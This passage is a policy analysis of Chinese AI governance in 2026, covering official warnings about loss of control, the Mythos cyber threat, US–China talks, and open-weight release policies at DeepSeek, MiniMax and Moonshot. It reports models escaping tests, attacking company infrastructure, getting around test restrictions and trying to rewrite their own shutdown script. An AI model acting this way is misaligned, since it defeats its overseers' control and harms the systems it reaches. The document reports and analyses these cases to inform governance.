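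The term "controllable" (可控) is also hard to interpret. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explains in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (2026) that in the 2010s, "controllable" AI meant roughly that China controlled its own technology. From the early 2020s, some documents also used the term to mean human control over AI, and officials now apply it to industrial machinery too.

### Xi's speech of 17 July

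Xi gave the speech at the World AI Conference, which he was attending in person for the first time. He discussed openness and innovation first, then risk and control, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. In much of the speech, he made an offer to developing countries and foreign businesses, contrasting China with the United States without naming it. Sheehan calls the speech Xi's most detailed discussion of AI so far.

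Xi first told countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing", and his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), Graham Webster cites that second point to disagree with some observers who concluded that Xi had settled the argument over freely downloadable models. Webster traces the pairing of openness and security to a 2014 statement by Xi that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development.

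Most of Xi's main phrases on both subjects have a history:

| What Xi called for in July 2026 | Where it had appeared before | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Open source and openness | The national AI plan of 2017 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 | No |
| AI that always stays under human control | Ethics guidelines of 2021 and the 2023 initiative | No |
| AI laws and monitoring of risks | A meeting of the Politburo, the Party's top leaders, in April 2025 | No |
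| Measures against "loss of control" of AI | A Politburo meeting in January 2026, about future technologies in general | Yes, for AI specifically |

CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) is a translation of the state media summary of the 2025 meeting. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the new phrase, "loss of control" (失控), in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments. As far as she knows, Xi had never before spoken of it as a risk of AI in particular.

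Xi repeated old language on openness and added new language on control. The new language came near the end, just after an ancient saying about adapting to change, when he asked officials to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan found this much stronger than the usual official remarks about keeping up with technology. He also would have expected a firmer endorsement of open models if the leadership had fully committed to them.

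Arcesati thinks Xi's new phrase probably refers to AI systems misbehaving, but sees no clear sign that Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way that Western researchers do. The phrase may therefore not refer to a model that escapes its makers' control. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a diplomatic motive. She argues that leaders treated the dangers of the models themselves as remote while Chinese models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she argues, China gains credibility abroad by showing that it shares other countries' concerns.

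Both explanations could be true. A warning about losing control could put off the people being asked to adopt the technology, which makes it slightly more believable. But buyers may prefer a supplier who sounds careful. Xi didn't mention cyber attacks, Mythos, or Kimi K3, which Moonshot had presented the day before. Those omissions prove little, since he was speaking in general terms to foreign guests.

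### The cooperation body in Shanghai

The conference also marked the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed a year earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that state media called it an intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that would promote global AI governance. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group described WAICO as a response to Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement on AI supply chains whose members include Japan, Britain, Australia and India.

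Alongside the founding, Xi made specific offers to developing countries. Over five years, China would provide 5,000 places on AI training courses, set up cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and help 30 countries use an AI weather-warning system. Sheehan takes the training offer to mean 5,000 people in total and thinks the programme could be very modest unless the training is extensive.

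None of these offers involves testing a model or warning other countries about a dangerous one. They do address the complaint that poorer countries depend on technology that others can withhold, which the US export order in June had made more convincing. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China thinks the offer is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found such bodies, which have mostly had little success. She wants to see a broader range of countries join before calling it a success. WAICO could eventually pass warnings about software flaws to governments that have no testing institute, but China would first have to decide what it was willing to share.

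### The state security minister's article

Chen Yixin, who runs the MSS, published his article on 13 September in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the CAC's journal. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) gives the original title, which calls for a 安全 "barrier" around AI and for its healthy and orderly development. The journal's likely readers are Chinese officials and companies that deal with internet regulation, so it would be an unusual place to address Washington.

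Chen began with Xi rather than with danger. In the translation by Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, he first sets out eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI, starting with its role as a strategic industry. Only after telling officials that China must develop AI did he list six risks. Martin and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) describe them in the same order:

1. Threats to political security, such as hostile groups using AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict.
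2. Cyber attacks that are cheaper and need less skill.
3. Espionage and leaks of data.
4. Foreign technology controls and monopolies.
5. The use of algorithms in governing society, and laws that lag behind the technology.
6. Changes in warfare.

This order is better evidence of the outlook of Chen's ministry than of a judgement about AI. Chinese national security doctrine treats political security as the foundation of everything else, so a minister of state security would probably put it first in an article on almost any subject. Chen may well care more about rumours than about hacking, but the order is weak evidence that he does.

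The cyber passage is more revealing because it is specific. Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in attack and defence. He wrote that some countries and organisations could now find flaws quickly and in large numbers, link them into an attack and carry out complex intrusions. He called this a serious risk to China's critical infrastructure. But he did not accuse anyone of using either model against China, and *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) notes that he gave no example of an attack.

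Chen's description of the technology is close to what the British government and the Five Eyes agencies had already written. It also matches AISI's test results, so a reader can accept the technical claim without trusting Chen. Chen's account adds an adversary, since the company that controls Mythos and the government that regulates it are both rivals to China, whereas Britain saw a dangerous model in the hands of a friendly company.

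Chen's complaint about foreign controls fits less well with the rest of his argument. He criticised export restrictions and "closed-source ecosystems", and called AI an "international public good". Yet Mythos is dangerous to China because of what it can do, and making such a model open would also make it available to every criminal group. Chen could reply, as many supporters of open models do, that defenders would have it too. That argument is respectable, but it is in some tension with his warning that AI lowers the skill an attacker needs.

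Chen did not discuss China's own cyber operations. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to search for flaws and had found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two members of the group as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. Earlier in the year, Martin's news organisation had also reported on leaked documents that appeared to describe a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. Chen's silence is unsurprising, since intelligence chiefs rarely write about their own operations and Beijing routinely denies having any. But it means the article covers only what others could do to China with AI and leaves out how China could use it, which the MSS must also think about.

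The choice of models is similarly one-sided. Chen named two models, both American, although Chinese models had also improved at attacking software. Ten days later a Chinese reading club published *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou, 2026), which celebrated GLM-5.3's score on the CyberGym test as the best in the world, ahead of Mythos 5. Zhou treats a high score in attacking software as a national achievement, whereas Chen treats it as a threat. Zhou has much less authority than a serving minister, but the contrast shows that a model's owner can affect how it is described as much as its abilities do.

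On 16 September China Daily summarised Chen's article for foreign readers. The English report kept the references to hostile forces and foreign spies and the criticism of technology barriers, but left out the names of the two American models. Xi was due in Washington a week later. An editor may have cut the names as a minor detail, but foreign newspapers had put them in their headlines two days earlier. If Chen had named the models mainly to put pressure on the United States, state media would have had good reason to repeat the names in English.

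Chen asked his Chinese readers for a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warnings, stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments, specific laws covering AI from research to use, and more work on Chinese chips and software. Several of these measures would give the security services more to do. He also complained that some people in China send sensitive information abroad by putting it into foreign AI products.

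### The Party journal's warning

*Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth") is the Communist Party's main theory journal. On 16 November it published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), an essay on the difficulties of governing AI worldwide. The essay is signed Qing Yuan, with no post or institution given, so it has the journal's authority but not that of any ministry.

In a sentence that attracted attention abroad, Qing wrote that frontier models already show 脱离人类约束的迹象, "signs of breaking away from human constraints". In the same sentence, Qing wrote that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even come to threaten human survival (威胁人类生存). The post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that some Chinese readers take the term for intelligence explosion, 智能爆发, more loosely,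 as a burst of progress. It also reports Sheehan's view that Qing's language on existential risk is the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

Qing's essay shares two long passages, almost word for word, with an earlier commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), which *Qiushi*'s website published on 24 July about the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. In one passage, Zhong and Qing call for laws, monitoring and emergency systems that keep AI under human control. In the other, they oppose stretching the idea of national security. Both passages come from Xi's speech, which any author in *Qiushi* would have read, so they are almost no evidence of what Zhong or Qing thinks.

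In July, Zhong asked whether AI could escape control and cited foreigners' views in response. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, put the chance at 10 to 20 per cent. Elon Musk also thought it was a danger, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought people were projecting their own behaviour onto machines. Zhong concluded that more and more people considered the risk real, and blamed America's market-led approach for what had happened at Hugging Face.

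In the November essay, Qing no longer relies on foreigners to describe the danger but states it directly. The essay presents the danger as a problem for every country and extends it from loss of control to human survival. It also appeared in the printed journal, not only on the website. This is a considerable change in less than four months, especially after the talk of fearmongering in September.

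But Qing did not propose slowing AI development, testing models before release or limiting what Chinese companies may build. The essay recommends that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust. This order leaves the most dangerous problem until last, which may be surprising from someone who believes that AI may threaten human survival. Qing argues that rivalry has destroyed so much trust that a broad agreement is out of reach for now, which is probably true of US–China relations.

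Qing also complained that countries have no common rules for reporting software flaws. According to the essay, a single flaw in a widely used open-source model damaged companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and conflicting rules delayed the response. Qing did not mention that some of those conflicts come from China's own limits on sharing unpublished flaws with foreigners. Unlike Chen's silence about Chinese hacking, this omission is hard to excuse, because Qing had raised the subject. Qing also claimed that criminals had used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities, but the claim is impossible to check because the essay names no city.

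On 27 November the journal's website republished part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (Qiushi, 2026). This shorter version keeps the warning about human survival but omits the later passage accusing "individual countries" of imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, although it links to the full text. The editors evidently did not consider the warning a mistake. Republishing it does not make it government policy, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view.

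### What officials reportedly did in private

In August, Bloomberg reported on Chinese officials' private views, citing unnamed people. According to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, which retells the report, officials feared that someone could use Mythos as a cyber weapon against China and resented that Anthropic denies China access to the model even for ordinary purposes.

The officials were drafting countermeasures in case Washington acted first, including sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted firms. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had suggested sanctions against developers who stole intellectual property, and China's Commerce Ministry had replied that it would take "all necessary measures". Since Anthropic does not operate in China, penalizing it would have been mostly symbolic. But the threat was believable, because in June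 China had put export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon blacklisted Alibaba and the carmaker BYD.

A representative of a Chinese think tank also reportedly asked in Singapore for access to Mythos. The request fits the resentment that Bloomberg described, but it does not reveal a motive. A country might want the model to repair its own banks' software or to attack someone else's. The request also does not prove that the government ordered it.

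Scholars had made the same complaint publicly. In June, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that foreign researchers have long linked to the MSS, wrote *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). Li described Anthropic's selected partners as an exclusive club and argued that being cut off from advanced models would gravely threaten China's national security. Li concluded that China needed its own technology and could show the world a better way of governing it.

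The private reports make Chen's September article more believable, because officials were apparently worried about Mythos weeks before he named it. The reports are not conclusive, since people who speak to a foreign news agency a month before a summit may want the other side to hear them. But an official trying to strengthen China's negotiating position would have had little reason to invent the embarrassing details, such as resentment at being refused a closed American model while China was promoting open ones.

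### Talks with the United States

When Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance. Officials met in July, and the Chinese side defended distillation. Before the September summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that both countries were developing a more realistic and shared understanding of the risks, and that China feared the United States would use "security" to restrict Chinese technology (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

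Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own account of the visit. China's is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), and the American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo.

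*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported the White House's version, which differs from China's in one respect.

| Subject | China's list | The White House's account, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" |
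| Next meeting | In November 2026 | By November |
| Emergencies | A bilateral channel for AI incidents | The same |
| Terminology | Nothing | The leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" |

According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House wanted this term to replace "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list kept "AI", and Chinese officials' texts from November still use the ordinary Chinese term, 人工智能. So the two governments agreed on regular talks, a November meeting and a channel for incidents, but only the Americans recorded an agreement on the name.

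The channel is the most useful of these for cyber security, but China's list does not define an incident. An incident could be a model escaping from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, an AI-assisted attack by criminals, or an attack by one of the two governments. The countries would have very different reasons to report each. American headlines, including Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), described the channel as one for safety, which suggests accidents, while China's wording would also cover hostile acts. The list does not include a shared test, a limit on models or a promise about attacks on infrastructure, and it does not mention Mythos or US export controls on AI.

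Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. According to jacquesthibs, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. So far, only the US side has described the promised guardrails, and it has given few details.

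### Alarm, bargaining or control at home

Chinese officials might be warning about AI because they fear it, because they want the United States to drop its controls, or because they want more power over people and companies in China. They could have more than one of these motives, and the three main texts provide stronger evidence for some than for others.

The simplest argument for reading the statements as real alarm is that the danger is real. Chinese banks and power companies also run software with flaws that Mythos can find, and Anthropic does not let Chinese defenders use it. Chen's public warning matches what officials reportedly said in private, but the alarm in his article is about a rival's weapon. The evidence for a fear that models themselves might escape control is Xi's new phrase, Qing's essay and the governance framework that TC260 published in September. Brian Tse, who heads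 Concordia AI, told AFP that Beijing sees AI as closer to electricity or the car than to a "god-in-a-box", although recent incidents have made it a higher priority.

China still has no compulsory test of whether AI models can help attack computer systems. This is the best evidence that its government is not alarmed, but governments often react slowly to dangers they believe are real, and the United States has no compulsory test either.

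The timing of the statements and their criticism of foreign restrictions are weaker evidence for the bargaining explanation than they seem. Chen's article came out ten days before Xi's visit to the United States, and Qing's essay three days before the Shenzhen meeting. But *Qiushi* comes out twice a month, so with two summits in two months, one of its issues was likely to appear near a meeting. Xi, Chen and Qing all criticised foreign restrictions, but that complaint is much older than Mythos. In its 2023 initiative, China already objected to countries that obstruct others' AI development. Because the complaint appears in nearly every text, whatever the subject, it cannot explain why one of them contains something new.

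The timing also counts against bargaining as the main motive for the warnings. They became stronger after the September visit produced an AI dialogue and progress on tariffs, when a negotiator might have softened them. Eight days after the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*'s website repeated the strongest warning but left out the criticism of export controls. Bargaining better explains the countermeasures that officials drafted in August and were holding back in case Washington acted first.

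Chen's article shows the desire for control at home most clearly. It puts rumours before hacking, and its remedies include more monitoring and tougher reviews. Qing's essay doesn't fit this motive well, because it is mostly about international institutions and its proposals would require little of Chinese companies or citizens. Webster also doubts that the leadership feels threatened by dissidents with AI. People in China must verify their identity to get online, and the state already watches the platforms that reach large audiences. If Webster is right, Chen was asking for more of a power the state already has plenty of, as security ministries everywhere tend to do.

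On this evidence, Chinese officials probably do fear American attack capability. Their fear of models escaping control is newer, and it is less clear that it is genuine. Bargaining and domestic control mostly explain how officials want to respond to these fears. Chen could be sincerely worried about Mythos and still propose a solution that enlarges his ministry.

Future behaviour could separate the motives better than more speeches:

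| If this happens | Real alarm predicts | Bargaining predicts | Control at home predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States eases its technology controls | Warnings continue | Warnings fade | Warnings continue |
| China creates the monitoring platform Chen wants | It tests models' ability to attack | It does little | It mostly watches speech and foreign contacts |
| China changes its rules for releasing models | A compulsory cyber test, even for popular Chinese models | A test only in return for US concessions | Stricter content checks |
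| A Chinese model breaks into another company's network | Beijing tells Washington | Beijing tells Washington only if it gets something back | Beijing deals with it quietly |

The last case would be the most informative, because admitting such a failure would embarrass a Chinese company and weaken the claim that American carelessness is the problem. It is plausible, since Kimi K3 has already got around AISI's test restrictions. But governments would probably keep any message sent through the incident channel secret, so outsiders are more likely to learn from a change in the release rules.

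## China's choice over open weights and foreign access

China has not changed its release rules so far. Under the 2023 measures, a company needs no separate approval to publish a model's weights, and Chinese companies have continued to publish them, including those of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. But since the summer, officials have discussed limits on foreign access, a legal scholar has proposed three levels of control, and several leading developers have announced their own limits.

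### What a developer gives up by publishing

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, and users can remove its safeguards. They run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what it does. Anthropic noticed criminal use of its model and closed the accounts involved after the espionage campaign of 2025, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do this for copies that users run themselves.

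Defenders benefit from the same freedom because they can examine an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on a machine with no internet connection. AsiaOne reports that Chinese developers promote open weights partly on these grounds. The best example so far is Hugging Face, which fell back on GLM-5.2 in July after closed models' filters blocked its investigation.

A closed model could have done the same job if Hugging Face had already had an account cleared for security work. But a small company under attack for the first time probably has no such account, and it can't wait for approval while an intruder is in its network. The intruder can download GLM-5.2 too, so open weights help defenders most where they can patch quickly.

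Hardware limits who can use the largest models. Webster notes that running the most capable ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, as is common, they take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes each. That rules out most hobbyists but not a criminal group that can rent the processors.

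### Why Beijing has favoured open models

A shortage of computing power largely explains why Chinese companies publish their models' weights. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. A company with few processors struggles to serve users around the world while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own processors. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to a published model, which helps them compete with Nvidia.

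Openness can also help Chinese companies overcome distrust in the United States. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in an interview that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API", meaning a service that runs on the company's own servers. In poorer countries, the Chinese government hopes to gain influence. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will come to accept the technical standards that go with them.

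Cheung and Wang add a security reason for open weights. A Chinese bank, ministry or military unit that has a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off access. With a closed Chinese model, the data would stay in the country, but the supplier could still withdraw the model.

That last reason applies only to users in China. The government could in principle restrict the weights to Chinese institutions, though a file held by thousands of domestic users would soon leak. The commercial and diplomatic benefits depend on foreigners getting the weights. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, Meinhardt and Nong (2025) judged that state support had contributed substantially to the success of open models but was not guaranteed to continue.

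### The commerce ministry's meetings

Between early June and early July 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce met technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the country's top AI models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among those present. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, not all of whom confirmed every detail. The ministry and the companies did not answer Reuters' questions.

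| What Reuters' sources described | How many sources |
|---|---|
| Talks about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones | Three |
| Limits on open models as well as closed ones | Two |
| Limits that might apply only to future models | Two |
| Treating any leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence | One |
| Restricting who may fund Chinese AI start-ups | One |

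The talks probably took place, since three sources agree that they did. The ideas about theft and funding are much less certain, because one person could have mistaken a passing remark for a plan. Two of the sources also said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos and thought Washington might use it against China. The US order against Anthropic's models on 12 June gave officials a recent example of a government cutting off foreign users.

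In October, China proposed export controls on AI cyber tools. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malicious software, and restrict exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft cites the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. The government asked for public comment before putting the rules into force.

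The draft's limits are narrower than those Reuters described in July, because they cover cyber tools rather than advanced models in general. They are hard to apply to a general-purpose model that writes ordinary software and also finds flaws. If officials count such a model as a tool for finding vulnerabilities, a company might need permission to publish its weights worldwide. If they count only products built for that purpose, Kimi K3.1 Pro is unaffected. Moonshot published that model's weights within weeks of the draft, which suggests the company expected the narrower reading or that officials had not objected.

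### The three-tier proposal

A possible model for broader rules came from a roundtable that the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May. Chen Bing, a law professor at Nankai University, proposed three tiers:

1. Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to register it with a regulator.
2. Strategic and frontier technology would need a security assessment and would come under export controls.
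3. Developers would in principle not release core technology that affects national security, or would release it only to a limited, strictly controlled group.

Reuters summarised the third tier as barring public release or restricting models to domestic use. Some scholars want to go further. Huang Li, whose research has state funding, proposes a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help someone find vulnerabilities. Taken literally, that would cover almost every model that can program, because finding faults in code is part of programming.

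Chen Bing's version is more workable, but it requires someone to decide which tier each model belongs in. Without a compulsory test of how well models can attack computer systems, officials would have to rely on developers' own figures or foreign results, such as AISI's.

The proposal has no legal force, and a roundtable at a court does not commit the Ministry of Commerce or the CAC to anything. But the idea has spread beyond academics. Cheung and Wang report that by late July a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining it to the general public. They think Beijing is moving towards such a system. Both the October draft and the proposal would restrict dangerous technology and leave the rest open.

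### Deals, investigations and travel

The authorities have been much stricter about companies and people leaving China than about models. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. In early June new rules tightened control over foreign deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data. Sources told Reuters that the government was also investigating whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export-control law. The Straits Times has reported that China extended travel curbs to top AI staff at private companies.

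Restricting engineers' travel can help the government protect its companies' ability to make models, even while it lets them release the weights for anyone to download. A rival cannot learn from the weights how the company chose its data, which experiments failed or how to build the next version. The people who built the model know these things, and a buyer that acquires the company gets both them and their methods.

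These measures are weak evidence that Beijing is worried about cyber risk, because a state that wanted only to keep AI talent at home would also have blocked the Manus deal. They do show how quickly Beijing can act against a particular company, with or without a general AI law.

### What might change Beijing's mind

The Chinese government could stop a company from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He is probably right about Kimi K3, because the British and American assessment came out before Moonshot published the weights. His inference is less certain for earlier models. No rule required anyone to test their ability to attack computer systems, so officials may have allowed some releases without knowing what the models could do.

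In his view, officials will restrict open releases only when the security risks that they cannot reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. He thinks three considerations matter more than political dissent:

- **Cyber attacks.** China was already vulnerable to capable foreign governments, so a stronger open model changes the form of that threat more than its size. A new attacker also needs skill, computing power and a motive. A disaster traced to a Chinese model could still change officials' minds, because of the damage to China's systems and reputation.
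- **Biological and chemical weapons.** A convincing demonstration that a model could help make one might alarm the leadership. Even then, officials could order developers to remove dangerous material from training data, and let them keep publishing.
- **Being second.** Chinese models trail American ones, so Chinese experts expect Americans to meet new dangers first. Beijing may think it will have time to block a release after watching something go wrong in the United States.

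The last consideration assumes that Chinese models trail American ones by long enough for Beijing to learn from American problems. AISI estimates the lag for open-weight models at four to seven months, and a serious problem with a new American model may take that long to appear and be understood. An American company can switch off a closed model when a problem emerges. If the equivalent Chinese model's weights are already public when the problem is understood, Beijing will have learned of it too late to withhold them.

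*China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026) reports a contrary view, that China's policy may soon change. Mark Witzke, who studies US–China technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen in July that as open models approached Mythos's level of risk, China might decide, as the United States had, that they were too dangerous to release.

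In August Webster asked what would happen when a Chinese open-weight model became as capable as Mythos. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and Beijing let Moonshot publish it. The release is good evidence for Webster's view that the government's threshold depends on more than a model's scores. It does not refute Witzke, who made no firm prediction. The October draft also shows that officials have begun to treat some AI cyber capabilities as too dangerous to export. For now, though, developers are doing more than the state to limit open releases.

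### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will manage what it calls systemic risks. The fullest account, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), lists four risk areas: cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, arguing that they speed up research, let outsiders inspect models and reduce dependence on any single supplier.

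DeepSeek will approve hosted and downloadable releases separately. A model that passes for the company's website may fail as a download, because the website's filters run on DeepSeek's servers and do not come with the weights. Testers must turn those filters off when they examine any model the company plans to publish, since other people will be able to run it without them.

DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the filters and 12 per cent with them. Testing only the filtered, hosted version would have missed most of that behaviour.

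The testers ask what a model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. For each risk area, they compare the model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then place it in one of three tiers. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, notes that a model's overall ranking does not count, so an otherwise mediocre model can face strict conditions if it is unusually good at hacking.

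| Tier in one risk area | Compared with other models | What DeepSeek requires before publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but weaker than the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, consideration of a staged release, and approval by the ethics committee |
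| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that documents a safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept, and the analysis estimates how far the model is from it. Assessors record the likelihood and severity of each harm, their own uncertainty, what the release adds to existing dangers, and how it contributes to risks that build up over time. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may delay the release, use a different version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

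The ethics committee has at least seven members from management and the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. The teams that test models must be independent of those that release them. DeepSeek will publish a summary of the results and its reasons for the release with each model. But it has not promised to publish the full analysis behind an L3 decision, so outsiders could not check the safety margin in the cases where it matters most.

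### One model through the test

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model called Crane. The company tests each model with every filter off and scores its ability in each risk area out of 100. The scores are invented, and the policy relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

| Risk area | Crane | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Crane's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
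| Cyber attacks | 66 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 45 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 52 | 55 | 65 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 58 | 60 | 75 | L1 |

DeepSeek first considers offering Crane on its website. The filters there block nearly all requests for help with attacks, and staff can close suspicious accounts, so the company approves the hosted version. It cannot count on either protection if it publishes the weights. Because Crane is in L2 for cyber attacks, the company needs a red-line analysis and the committee's consent before publishing them.

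The analysts find that Crane could help a moderately skilled criminal break into poorly defended networks, and the committee refuses to let DeepSeek release the weights. DeepSeek retrains the model without some of its cyber material, and the score falls from 66 to 62. Crane is still in L2, but the analysts now judge the risk acceptable. The committee agrees to let selected security researchers have the weights a month before the public.

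If another company published an open-weight model that scored 70 during that month, even the original Crane, with its score of 66, would fall into L1. DeepSeek could then publish Crane after an ordinary assessment, without a red-line analysis or a vote, even though its capabilities had not changed.

There is a good argument for this, since criminals who can download the stronger model gain little from Crane, and a refusal would deprive honest users for almost no benefit. But it makes the strictness of DeepSeek's rules depend partly on its least cautious capable rival. The upper boundary also moves. If the leading closed model improves from 80 to 95, a model that scores 82 drops from L3 to L2. Only the red line is meant to stay fixed, and L1 models need no red-line analysis.

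On current results, the L2 conditions are broad enough that DeepSeek could build a model stronger than Mythos 5 and still publish the weights, if it uses Kimi K3.1 Pro and OpenAI's Astra models as its comparisons.

The comparison may be unreliable. If Crane's successor and the leading closed model both have a true 70 per cent chance of finishing a cyber range, and each gets ten runs, the successor will finish fewer runs than the closed model about 40 per cent of the time. A company that relied on the raw count would then put the successor in L2 when it belonged in L3. DeepSeek may also find it hard to test the closed models directly, since Anthropic prohibits use of its products in China.

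### What MiniMax and Moonshot held back

In early December, the Chinese start-up MiniMax announced M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters. The company restricted some abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a limited number of institutions. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, describes these as "compliant domestic research institutions".

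MiniMax cited its own tests, in which M4 had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weakness and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. M4 had also escaped a test environment and attacked the company's infrastructure, after which MiniMax strengthened its defences.

MiniMax had been more open only weeks earlier, when it published attacks that an internal model had helped discover, as TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) describes. The two decisions are compatible. Those attacks were on experimental encryption schemes, and publishing them showed the designers what to fix, but releasing a model that can find such attacks would let anyone find more, including in systems that people already use.

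Moonshot tried another method with Kimi K3.1 Pro. ChinaTechNews reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and practice tasks but kept general programming. Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It met that aim, because the strongest closed models were still ahead. But the model matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, which supports AISI's view that attack ability largely follows from programming ability. MiniMax's restriction could be just as weak if the company publishes M4's weights and has only taught the model to refuse, since users could train the refusals away.

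### State pressure, prudence or commerce

None of the three companies is known to have acted on an order. MiniMax's plan comes closest to what officials and legal scholars had been discussing. It reserves the restricted abilities for domestic institutions, which matches the third tier of Chen Bing's proposal almost exactly and would also stay within the limits of the October draft. MiniMax probably had the coming rules in mind, since a company worried only about misuse could have included trusted foreign software makers, as Anthropic did.

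It also had a strong reason of its own, since the model had attacked its infrastructure. Commercial motives don't explain the decision well, because a few research institutions are a small market and security companies worldwide would have paid for a model that finds unknown flaws.

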